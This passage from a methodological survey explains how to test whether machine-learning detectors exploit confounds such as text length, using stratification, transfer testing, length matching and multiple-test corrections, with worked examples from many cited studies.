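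An imbalance is a bigger problem in transfer testing. The model trained on the unbalanced long texts also classifies every short text as machine-written, which is correct for only 20% of them.

| Training texts | Most accurate rule | Accuracy on long texts | Accuracy on short texts | AUROC in each stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Long means machine | 80% | 80% | 0.70 |
| Long only | Always machine | 80% | 20% | 0.70 |
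| Short only | Always human | 20% | 80% | 0.70 |
| Long only, classes balanced | Marker means machine | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

Neuroscientists use transfer testing to find out whether the brain represents something in the same way in two situations. Chen, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice in a T-shaped maze. In one context the mice performed a memory task for water, and in the other they explored freely. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a mouse's location from its neural activity in one context, then tested each classifier in both contexts. They combined the four accuracies into a single measure of divergence:

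divergence = ½ × (accuracy within A + accuracy within B − accuracy from A to B − accuracy from B to A).

In the length example, the unbalanced models would give a divergence of ½ × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 0.6, although the marker means the same thing in long and short texts. With balanced classes, all four accuracies are 0.7 and the divergence is zero. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem because the mice chose where to spend their time, so they matched the amount of data and the share of each location across contexts before comparing accuracies. They still concluded afterwards that the neurons encoded location differently during the task.

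Chen and colleagues also warn against the simpler test of training one classifier in each context and comparing the two on the same test data. Two classifiers trained on different samples are never quite identical, so with enough test data their accuracies will differ significantly even if the neural code is the same in both contexts.

### Reading the results together

A predictor that was trained on all the data and stays above chance within strata is using something besides the attribute. It may also be using the attribute, like the detector that combines length and marker. If models trained on single strata also perform well on the other strata, the simplest explanation is that one rule works in all of them.

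If the pooled predictor falls to chance within strata, its success on the whole collection must come from differences between strata, so it relies on the attribute or something that varies with it. If models trained within the strata also stay at chance, there is no evidence that the same inputs could have supported a better predictor, although weak models or small samples could also produce this result.

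When the pooled predictor is at chance within strata but a model trained inside a stratum is not, the inputs contain a signal that the pooled predictor failed to use. One possible reason is that the signal predicts opposite labels in different strata. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, illustrate this with two groups of people. A positive value of one feature always means a positive label in the larger group and a negative label in the smaller one. A separate linear classifier for each group can be perfect, but no single linear classifier can be better than chance on both groups at once, even if group membership is one of its inputs.

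The other possible reason is that the signal is the same everywhere and the model didn't learn it in training. Transfer testing can distinguish the two. If the marker indicated machine authorship in both long and short texts, a model trained on long texts would have an AUROC of 0.70 on short ones. If it indicated machine authorship in long texts and human authorship in short texts, the transferred model would have an AUROC of 0.30.

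The reverse can also happen, where a pooled predictor scores above chance within strata but models trained on a single stratum do not. This usually means each stratum had too few examples to learn from, so a fair comparison needs a pooled model trained on the same number of examples as each single-stratum model.

### Why training can miss a signal

A model trained on 2,000 texts could miss a marker that a model trained on 1,000 would find. The marker adds nothing to yes-or-no accuracy, as the table shows, but it does lower cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers train on, which depends on the probability given to the correct class. With length alone, the average uncertainty is 0.72 bits per text, and adding the marker reduces it to 0.65. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model able to combine the clues would therefore learn both. If it doesn't, the cause has to be the course of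 training, the limits of the model or the amount of data.

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. Each example contributes to the adjustment in proportion to how far its predicted probability is from the truth. Once an easy feature has made the prediction nearly correct, the example contributes almost nothing to learning a second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation". Its analysis assumes a class in which every example has one telltale feature and only some have another, and shows that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. In one test, the experimenters brightened all the photographs of dogs and darkened all those of cats, and the network classified the pictures by brightness alone.

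*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory and includes a very small demonstration. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The experimenters then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just fit between the clouds, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization (ways of discouraging overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

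The paper also proves a version of the effect for a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled. In that network, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. The paper's remedy, "spectral decoupling", penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, and it restored the curved boundary in the crescent task.

The more often a shortcut is right, the less training pushes a model to learn another signal. A logistic model adds up weighted clues and converts the total to a probability. If it starts by giving every text a 50% chance, each of the 700 machine texts with the marker pushes the marker's weight up by 0.5, and each of the 300 human texts with the marker pushes it down by 0.5, for a net push of 200. Once the model has learned length, its error is 0.2 on texts where length is right and 0.8 where it is wrong, and the net push on the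 marker falls to 128, which is still substantial. If length were right for 99% of the texts, the push would drop to about 8.

This makes stratified training difficult. If length predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, each stratum of 1,000 texts would include only ten from the rarer class, so a model trained within it would have little to learn from. The most striking demonstrations use a cue that determines the label completely. In the cat and dog photographs, every bright picture is a dog, so a stratum of bright pictures contains no cats. Stratified training is therefore least able to reveal starvation when the cue is strongest, which is also when starvation is most severe.

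### Simple features and the amount of data

A related explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would also help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one. A handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Every network used only the digit, including very large networks and combinations of several, and replacing the vehicle did not change the predictions.

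A network can also neglect the more informative feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied images whose class depends on texture. Fine detail, spread over many high-frequency components, predicted the class better than the few low-frequency components that describe broad patterns of light and dark, but networks still learned from the low-frequency components.

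Recent work suggests that this bias depends on training choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar digit-and-object pictures and changed only the activation function, the formula that each hidden unit applies to its input. A network with the standard function, ReLU, relied mostly on the digit. Other functions, optimized for the purpose, could steer the network toward either the digit or the object. With enough training, however, the network returned to relying mainly on the simple feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect the training procedure to matter. In its model, shortcuts have an early advantage. Computing each step from the whole dataset favors shortcuts, while the random variation in steps from small batches favors the features that are strictly correct.

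The amount of data also matters, and splitting a dataset into strata leaves less in each one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to record the labels given the model's predictions. The first number is fixed for a given model, while the second grows with every example. A crude shortcut therefore gives the shortest description of a small dataset, and a complex rule gives a shorter one only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than its added complexity requires.

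They tested this by training networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Color was easier to learn than the digit's shape but predicted the label less reliably. As the training set grew, networks switched from color to shape. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. More data was not always better, though. In another version, a watermark revealed each picture's source, which helped predict the label. Networks relied on shape at moderate training set sizes but switched to the watermark when they had more data.

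In the length example, this theory gives a reason to expect less from stratified training. Splitting the data removes the competing cue, which should make the marker easier to learn, but it also removes half of the evidence. The marker saves 0.077 bits per text, or about 154 bits over the whole collection and 77 bits over one stratum. If describing the marker takes 100 bits, it is worth learning from all 2,000 texts but not from 1,000.

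The calculation assumes that the pooled model can combine the marker with length. Marty and colleagues compare models that each use a single feature, and acknowledge that real networks can blend several. A learner limited to one feature would use length rather than the marker no matter how many texts it was trained on, because length alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and the marker alone leaves 0.88. After pooled training, such a learner would perform at chance within each stratum, but it could learn to use the marker if trained within either one.

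### Training on runs of the same task

Most tasks in the agent collections have too few runs to train a separate predictor for each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead trained one ranker on all the tasks, using only comparisons between a failed and a successful run of the same task by the same model. The ranker scores each run and is trained to score the failed run higher. Anything the two runs share, such as the task description, adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Recognizing hard tasks therefore doesn't help the ranker, but it can still combine evidence from hundreds of tasks.

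If pooled training had hidden a strong early signal, this ranker should have detected it. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five. The ordinary predictor scored 0.509 after one turn, so changing the training helped a little, but the ranker was still far below the level at which stopping runs early would save resources. Early predictions therefore seem to be weak mostly because the first few turns contain little signal, at least for a model with these features.

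The FailFast–RestartSmart monitor uses the same idea, training partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It reportedly cuts token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. But it raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, and its training also uses intermediate test results, so these results are consistent with the weak early signal.

Bulut had 256 attempts at each math problem, enough to train a separate probe for each of the 22 problems with a usable mix of right and wrong answers. After four tokens, the probes' average AUROC was 0.476, with a confidence interval that included chance, but three probes stood out with scores of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. When Bulut shuffled the labels within problems, the best of the 22 probes scored between 0.53 and 0.76, so luck alone probably doesn't explain all three high scores.

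On the same three problems, a probe trained on other problems scored 0.93, 0.86 and 0.33. Wrong answers to the first two were unusually short, a pattern that carried over between problems. In the third, right and wrong answers had similar lengths, and the transferred probe ranked them in the wrong order more often than not. Transfer testing alone would have missed a signal that seems specific to the third problem, though the estimate of that signal is rough because there were only 17 wrong answers to train on.

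### Networks with 8, 16, 32 or 64 hidden units

An early case of stratified training involves the number of units in a network's hidden layers. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could predict a trained network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on any images. Most of their work used convolutional networks of one fixed size. To check whether the findings held for another type of network, they also trained simple fully connected networks, 10,000 on each of two image datasets, CIFAR10 (objects and animals) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Within each network, all hidden layers had the same number of units, which was 8, 16, 32 or 64.

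The predictor was a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Its inputs were the mean, variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer. The researchers fitted a separate predictor for each dataset and size, on 80% of the networks, and tested it on the other 20%. They then applied it to networks of the other sizes. They measured success with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for CIFAR10:

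| Trained on networks with | Tested on 8 units | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.555 |
| 16 units | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.758 | 0.653 |
| 32 units | 0.624 | 0.742 | 0.925 | 0.787 |
| 64 units | 0.559 | 0.655 | 0.771 | 0.942 |

Results on SVHN were similar, with coefficients of 0.905 to 0.925 within a size and 0.627 to 0.809 across sizes. Changing both the size and the dataset lowered the coefficients to between 0.461 and 0.689.

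A coefficient of 0.942 means that the predictor correctly ordered about 97% of the pairs of equally sized networks. The weights therefore contain a strong signal about accuracy that does not come from the number of hidden units. Much of what the predictor learned at one size also works at other sizes, since even the lowest coefficient for CIFAR10, 0.555, means that it ordered about 78% of pairs correctly. The coefficients could fall as the difference in size grows because the relation between weights and accuracy changes, or because the weight statistics themselves shift with size, so that the forest's thresholds are in the wrong places.

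Unterthiner and colleagues wanted to show that prediction transfers across sizes and datasets, and they concluded that it does. They were not checking whether a predictor uses size as a shortcut. That would also have required a predictor trained on all four sizes together and tested within each, and a baseline given only the size. Without these, the results show that a predictor can work without using size, but not how much a predictor trained on mixed sizes would have relied on it.

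### Separate classifiers for each subgroup

Fairness researchers ask a practical version of the same question, whether people of different sexes or ethnic groups should have separate classifiers. Dwork and colleagues call such classifiers "decoupled". They define the cost of coupling as the largest gap, over all data distributions, between the loss of the best single classifier and that of the best set of separate ones. With two groups, this cost is at least 25 percentage points of accuracy for linear classifiers, even when they take group membership as an input. The same bound holds for decision trees of limited size. For trees of unlimited size, the cost is zero, because a tree can branch on group first and then treat each group separately.

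That is a worst case, and ordinary data may be far from it. Dwork and colleagues also tested decoupling on 47 public datasets, using the first yes-or-no feature in each as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Decoupling improved performance on many of the datasets and reduced it on far fewer. To help groups with little data, they used transfer learning, which lets a group's classifier also learn from other groups' examples. They note that treating protected groups separately is illegal for some purposes, such as hiring, in some jurisdictions.

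Wang, Hsu and Diaz (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare separate classifiers for each group with a single classifier that does not use the group. They derive conditions under which the group-blind classifier must do worse by a definite amount. With limited data, however, splitting does not always help, because each separate classifier has fewer training examples.

Decoupled classifiers can preserve a shortcut, so a gain from decoupling is not evidence against one. In the length example, the most accurate decoupled classifiers label every long text "machine" and every short text "human". Neither classifier can use length, since it doesn't vary in their training data. But a system that sends each text to the classifier for its length reproduces the length rule, with the same 80% accuracy. Fairness researchers may accept this if the group is legitimate evidence. An analyst who wants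 to exclude length has to score the separate classifiers within strata too.

Subgroups also differ in how much they need training examples of their own. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied the share of each subgroup in the data used to fine-tune a pretrained model. The model did better on some subgroups as their share rose. On others, such as the age groups in the hospital dataset MIMIC, it did equally well whether fine-tuning used only that subgroup or excluded it.

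## How fine the strata should be and how much data each needs

In the invented collection, every text had one of two lengths, so two strata held length fixed. Real texts come in hundreds of lengths. If "long" means anything above 300 words, a text of 310 words and a text of 2,000 words fall in the same stratum, and a detector that only measures length can still rank one above the other. Narrower strata reduce the variation in length within each stratum, but each contains fewer examples, and some will contain only one class.

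### How much of the attribute wide strata leave behind

The common advice to use about five strata goes back to William Cochran's 1968 paper *The Effectiveness of Adjustment by Subclassification in Removing Bias in Observational Studies*. Cochran considered studies that compare two groups, such as smokers and nonsmokers, whose death rates differ partly because one group is older. The bias is the part of the difference in average outcome that comes from age. An analyst can reduce it by dividing people into age strata of equal size, comparing the groups within each stratum and averaging the results. Two strata remove about 64% of the bias, three remove 79%, four 86%, five 90% and six 92%.

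These figures assume that the outcome changes linearly with age, that age has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups, and that the two average ages are not far apart. They cover only the bias from age. If that bias is very large to begin with, removing 90% of it can still leave enough to matter.

Cochran's result is about averages and is too optimistic for AUROC. Suppose that text lengths are uniformly distributed and that the share of machine-written texts rises linearly with length, from 0% to 100%. Ranking the texts by exact length gives a pooled AUROC of 0.833. With *K* strata of equal width, the same ranking has a pair-weighted within-stratum AUROC of 0.5 + *K* / (2*K*² + 1).

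| Strata | Share of the difference in average length removed | AUROC of exact length within strata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.833 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.722 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.598 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 0.550 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.525 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.510 |

Five strata remove nearly all of the difference in average length, but length alone still gets an AUROC of almost 0.60. AUROC depends only on which text in a pair scores higher, so a difference of two words counts as much as a difference of 500. Doubling the number of strata cuts the remaining difference in averages to about a quarter, but only halves the gap between the AUROC and chance.

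With five strata, length alone could therefore explain a detector's within-stratum AUROC of 0.58. The analyst can check this directly by giving the attribute-only predictor the exact length instead of the stratum and scoring it within the same strata as the detector.

### Comparing only examples of nearly equal length

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, made this check on detectors that estimate the probability that a function (a piece of source code) contains a security vulnerability. Their main dataset, PrimeVul, has 25,911 test functions, of which 695 are vulnerable. In the training data, 9.38% of the longest fifth of functions were vulnerable, compared with 0.27% of the shortest fifth.

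They used five strata, with boundaries at 79, 160, 300 and 660 tokens. Length can double within such a range, so they added a narrower condition, comparing each vulnerable function only with non-vulnerable ones within about 5% of its length. They then averaged the five AUROCs with equal weight. In the table, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are language models pretrained on code, and the bag-of-words baseline only counts identifiers and symbols.

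| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 |
| Bag of words | 0.848 | 0.647 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 |
| CodeT5 | 0.837 | 0.683 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 |

Within the 5% window, length has essentially no power to separate the classes, so the remaining scores of 0.65 to 0.71 must come from something else. The window also changed the ranking, as bag of words has the highest pooled AUROC of the five but the lowest matched AUROC apart from length.

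CodeBERT may still rely on length despite its matched AUROC of 0.670. Among the non-vulnerable functions alone, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with length. This matters in practice because fixing a vulnerability usually adds code. PrimeVul's test set includes 564 functions both before and after a fix, and CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher probability in only 41.9% of these pairs. Bian and colleagues' method, CFVul, trains on such pairs and averages its predictions over a fixed set of reference lengths. It raised the figure to 59.4%, while the length-matched AUROC barely changed, at 0.675.

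### How many examples a stratum needs

If a detector's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its within-stratum AUROC will be close to 0.5 but rarely exactly 0.5. The size of this random variation follows from the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test that counts the same pairs. In a stratum with *P<sub>s</sub>* positives and *N<sub>s</sub>* negatives and no tied scores, the number of correctly ranked pairs has a variance of *P<sub>s</sub>N<sub>s</sub>*(*P<sub>s</sub>* + *N<sub>s</sub>* + 1) / 12. Adding up the strata and dividing by the total number of pairs gives the standard deviation of the pair-weighted average:

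SD = √(sum of *P<sub>s</sub>N<sub>s</sub>*(*P<sub>s</sub>* + *N<sub>s</sub>* + 1) / 12) / (sum of *P<sub>s</sub>N<sub>s</sub>*).

In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured AUROC is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. To have an 80% chance of this, the detector's true AUROC must be another 0.84 standard deviations further from 0.5. The smallest AUROC above 0.5 that the test can reliably detect is therefore about 0.5 + 2.8 × SD.

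| Positives and negatives in one stratum | SD under chance | Smallest detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 200 and 800 | 0.023 | 0.56 |
| 10 and 990 | 0.092 | 0.76 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.191 | Above 1 |

With 10 positives and 40 negatives, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would usually be indistinguishable from guessing. Another 950 negatives would barely help, because the size of the rarer class limits the precision. Even with unlimited negatives, the standard deviation of the AUROC cannot fall below 1 / √(12*P*), where *P* is the number of positives. For 10 positives, this minimum is 0.091. If vulnerable functions are as rare in PrimeVul's test data as in its training data, the shortest fifth of the functions contains about 14 vulnerable ones. The AUROC for that fifth would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.077, and it makes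 up a fifth of the length-matched average.

Splitting the data adds much less noise to the average over strata than to the estimates for individual strata. Dividing 200 positives and 800 negatives into 20 strata of 10 positives and 40 negatives each raises the standard deviation of the pair-weighted average only from 0.0228 to 0.0230. The average loses most of the comparisons between texts, but those comparisons overlapped heavily and added little information. An analyst who only needs the average can therefore use narrow strata.

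This holds as long as every stratum has a reasonable mix of classes. Single-class strata drop out of the average, and they become common when the attribute predicts the label well. If 2% of the texts of a certain length are machine-written, a stratum of ten such texts has an 82% chance of containing no machine text. The formula also assumes independent examples. Texts by the same author, or repeated runs of the same task, make the true variation larger than the formula gives.

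Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, report enough about their strata for a reader to apply these calculations. They study AI agents that call software tools and sometimes invent an argument, such as a travel date the user never gave. Their Latent Critic is a small add-on that processes the conversation alongside the model and then names the invented argument. It detected invented arguments with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.915 for an external judge, a separate model that reads only the text. To test whether length explained the critic's advantage, they divided 303 tool calls into quartiles by number of characters. For this test, they also counted calls to the wrong tool as hallucinations.

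| Characters | Share hallucinated | Latent Critic AUROC | External judge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 0.447 | 0.966 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.042 |
| 90–127 | 0.608 | 0.965 ± 0.023 | 0.926 ± 0.029 |
| 128–173 | 0.584 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.019 |
| 174–853 | 0.697 | 0.955 ± 0.025 | 0.903 ± 0.040 |
| 292 or more (top tenth) | 0.645 | 0.865 ± 0.080 | 0.803 ± 0.106 |

Given the base rates, a rule that used only the length quartile would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.59. Each quartile has about 76 calls, so the standard deviation of the AUROC under chance is about 0.07. The critic's scores of 0.955 and above are far higher than either guessing or length would produce.

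The top tenth contains only 31 calls, about 20 of them hallucinated. The critic leads the judge there by 0.062, which is less than the uncertainty in either score, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh say the sample cannot settle the comparison. The row is still useful as a weak sign that the critic gets worse on very long calls. The top quartile would hide such a decline because it spans calls from 174 to 853 characters.

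### Letting the data set the number of strata

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, use a rule to choose the number of strata. They try to detect false answers from a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Their features describe how easily attention carries information across the text. Answer length alone detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.96 on a sample from the benchmark HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

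Their "length-controlled AUROC" divides the answers into strata with equal numbers of examples. It uses the fewest strata for which each one has at least 25 positive-negative pairs, is not degenerate, and has an absolute rank correlation below 0.10 between score and length. Within each stratum, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length and keep the residual, the part of the score that the line does not predict. The final figure is the average of the strata's AUROCs on these residuals, weighted by each stratum's number of positive-negative pairs.

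This correction lowered raw AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC of length itself fell to about 0.50, while the best attention features stayed between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the model and benchmark. On HaluEval, two of these features stayed between 0.66 and 0.79 in five newer models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Dahlem and colleagues also varied the number of strata and the correlation limit, and the ranking of the features changed little across most settings.

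Several details affect how much weight these figures can bear:

- A stratum that barely meets the minimum might have five positives and five negatives. Its own AUROC would be nearly meaningless, although pair-weighting gives it little influence on the average.
- Length falls to 0.50 by construction, because a straight line predicts length from length perfectly. That result does not show that the correction also removes a curved dependence on length.
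- Dahlem and colleagues use the labels to choose whether high or low scores count as a warning, and report whichever direction gives an AUROC above 0.5. Under pure chance, this adds about 0.8 standard deviations on average.
- On HaluEval, the share of false answers runs from a few percent in the shortest quartile to about 99% in the longest. Nearly all the usable pairs therefore come from answers of middling length.

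The straight-line correction can also remove too much. If longer answers are more often false even within a stratum, a good detector will score them higher on average, and the correction will remove part of this real signal as if it were an effect of length. Fitting the line on true answers alone would avoid the problem. Bian and colleagues took a similar precaution by measuring the correlation between score and length only among non-vulnerable functions.

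Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives an example where the choice of correction changes the conclusion. The number of words in Qwen3-8B's working that seem to reveal doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted with an AUROC of 0.807 whether the model had solved a math problem. Keeping only the count's residuals from length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, while dividing the count by the answer's length lowered it from 0.815 to 0.611. Both results support Althoubi's view that the count mostly measures length, but some signal seems to remain only after the second correction.

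### Changing the number of strata

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, repeated an analysis of anomaly detectors with different numbers of strata. These detectors learn what normal texts look like and give high scores to texts that differ. The anomalies in the study's four collections were toxic conversations, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), hateful tweets and spam messages. Saghir's own score measures how far a text lies from normal texts on nine features of a language model's internal activations. The study compared it with adapted versions of three published scores, CED-1C, Input-D²H and Input-TV.

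Saghir divided the texts into up to ten strata of roughly equal size, skipped strata with only one class, and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each of the others. The results were averaged over five random draws. This changed the scores on spam as follows.

| Score | Raw AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Saghir's distance score | 0.828 | 0.848 |
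| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 |

Input-D²H had looked like the best of the four but turned out to depend almost entirely on length. With Input-TV, however, length seems to have hidden a signal. The spam messages were on average 2.34 times as long as the normal ones. If Input-TV rises for spam but falls for long texts, the two effects would cancel in the raw data and the signal would appear only after matching. Its detection score also rose after matching on the jailbreak collection, from 0.300 to 0.533, where the anomalies were 3.27 times as long. But Saghir points out that matching changes which texts are in the sample, and that could account for some of the rise.

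Matching for the distance score changed the sample a great deal. It kept 91% of the hateful-tweet data, 65% of the toxic conversations, 43% of the jailbreak data and 30% of the spam data. That left 59 messages per class in the spam data, so the spam result applies only to lengths that are common among both spam and normal messages.

Saghir also computed AUROC over all the retained texts together, so most pairs still compare texts from different strata. Matching prevents length from favoring either class in these pairs, but length differences still add noise to a score that depends on length, as they did for the detector in the balanced collection. Input-D²H's AUROC within strata could therefore be somewhat higher than 0.530.

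To check whether the strata were narrow enough, Saghir repeated the matching with 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 strata. The distance score's AUROC on spam was 0.846, 0.840, 0.848, 0.834 and 0.852, respectively. In each of the four collections, it varied by no more than 0.021. If leftover differences in length had produced the result, the AUROC should have drifted toward 0.5 as the strata narrowed, as the AUROC for length alone did in the calculated example, where it fell from 0.598 to 0.525. A stable score is good evidence that the strata are already narrow enough.

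### When the training set is smaller too

A fair comparison between pooled and within-stratum training also has to match the number of training examples. Suppose a detector trained on the whole collection has a pooled AUROC of 0.86, and a new detector, trained and tested only on long texts, has an AUROC of 0.60. The new detector learned from half as many texts, so some or all of the difference may come from the smaller training set rather than from length.

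To separate the two explanations, the analyst can train the same kind of detector on a random sample from the whole collection that is the same size as the stratum's training set. Repeating this perhaps 20 times shows how much the result depends on the sample. If these detectors still reach about 0.86 on held-out texts from the whole collection, the smaller training set did not lower performance. If they reach only 0.75, the smaller training set accounts for part of the drop.

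The analyst should also score the same detectors on long texts alone, where length helps much less. If they score 0.70 and the detector trained on long texts scores 0.60, training within the stratum hurt performance in some way other than removing the shortcut. One possible cause is class imbalance, since only 200 of the 1,000 long texts are human-written. For a fair comparison, the random samples should contain as many examples of each class as the stratum does.

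Bian and colleagues' results show why a control for the amount of training data is needed. They trained a separate CodeBERT for each of their five length strata, and the length-matched AUROC fell from 0.670 to 0.615. Both figures come from functions of nearly equal length, so losing length as a clue doesn't obviously explain the fall. The full training set has 5,574 vulnerable functions, but the stratum with the shortest functions has only about 100. Training a CodeBERT on a random fifth of the data would show how much of the fall comes from having fewer functions, and training one with only 100 vulnerable examples would show how much comes from their rarity.

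### Why cross-validation can fall below chance

Analysts with little data often use cross-validation, in which they hold out a few examples, train on the rest, test on the held-out ones, and repeat until they have tested every example once. In small balanced samples, this procedure can give results far below chance even when the data contain no signal.

The difficulty oracle for AI agents ranked every pair within a task in the wrong order once the calculation left out the run being scored. A predictor that learns only the share of machine texts in its training data has the same problem. In a stratum with ten texts of each class, holding out a machine text makes that share nine of 19, and holding out a human text makes it ten of 19. The predictor therefore gives every human text a higher machine score than any machine text, so its accuracy and AUROC are both zero.

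Holding out one text of each class at a time keeps the share constant and solves this problem. But *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same thing can happen with another attribute, even when every held-out set has equal classes. The paper's example is a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each presenting conditions A and B once. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced. The brain response is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, regardless of condition.

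| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions have an average of 15, and a t-test, which compares averages, correctly finds no difference. Suppose a researcher holds out run 1 and trains a classifier on the others. In those three runs, A has the values 10, 20 and 20, and B has 20, 10 and 10. The classifier learns that high values mean A, and gets both trials of run 1 wrong. It gets both trials wrong whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. Because the order is balanced over the whole experiment, removing one run leaves the opposite order in the majority. Holding out two runs with opposite orders would leave a balanced training set.

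Likewise, if an analyst has matched machine and human texts by length, each held-out set should be matched as well. As a more general safeguard, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis, including cross-validation, on data where the right answer is known. In their example, reaction times depend on trial order just as the brain responses do. A t-test on the reaction times does not detect the problem, but the cross-validated classifier would again score 0% and reveal it. For a length-matched collection, an analyst could run the procedure on only the lengths, and then on only random numbers. The score should be about 0.5 each time.

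An AUROC below 0.5 can also occur without this error, when a score ranks a real signal backward. On held-out tweets matched by length, Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 for hateful tweets, with no cross-validation involved. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine features, from the hateful tweets and the toxic conversations, reached 0.644, so the features did contain a signal. The average hateful tweet was farther from the normal reference than the average normal tweet, but the hateful tweets were more tightly clustered, so many of them ended up closer to it.

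### Testing many strata at once

An analyst who tests 20 strata at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result even if the detector performs at chance in all of them. With 10 positives and 40 negatives in each stratum, the best of such a detector's 20 AUROCs would average about 0.69 and the worst about 0.31. An analyst who reports only the stratum where a detector seems to work, or the one where it seems to fail, may therefore be reporting noise.

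Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, sorts the *p*-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Saghir tested the distance score on the four collections by shuffling labels within length strata, and obtained *p*-values of 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0055 and 0.016. After correction they are 0.002, 0.002, 0.011 and 0.016, so all four results remain significant.

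The correction has to cover every test the analyst ran. Althoubi studied whether a language model's confidence can improve majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Seven ways of weighting the votes, eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with plain voting. Five were significant at the 5% level before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance, and none survived Holm's method. The smallest *p*-value was 0.0161, far above the required threshold of 0.00018. Althoubi notes that an earlier version of the analysis corrected for each model separately, which made the correction about six times too weak.

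A single test of the pair-weighted average avoids most of this, and it can detect signals too weak to show in any one stratum. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.58 in each of the 20 small strata, a test of one stratum will detect the signal about 12% of the time, while a test of the average will detect it more than 90% of the time. But if the AUROC is 0.70 in half of the strata and 0.30 in the other half, the average is 0.50, and only the separate results can show that the detector picks up a signal.

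## Matching on several attributes at once

A detector of machine writing could exploit attributes besides length, such as topic or website, if the machine texts in a collection differ from the human texts in those attributes. To hold several attributes fixed, an analyst can cross them, so that all texts in a stratum agree on every attribute. The number of strata grows quickly because it is the product of the number of values each attribute has. Five length ranges, four topics and three websites make 60 strata, with an average of 33 texts each in a collection of 2,000. Adding five periods of publication makes 300 strata with an average of fewer than seven texts each, and many of these will contain only one class.

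Matching gives the same protection in a single test set. The analyst pairs each positive example with a negative one that has the same attributes and discards any examples without a partner. In the invented collection, the rarer class has 200 texts at each length, so the matched set has 800 texts. Machines wrote half of the texts at each length, so the length rule has an AUROC of 0.50 over the whole set.

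With many attributes, few examples have an exact match in the other class. Analysts then usually pair each example with the most similar one available, by an overall measure of similarity, and check afterwards how much the two classes still differ on those attributes.

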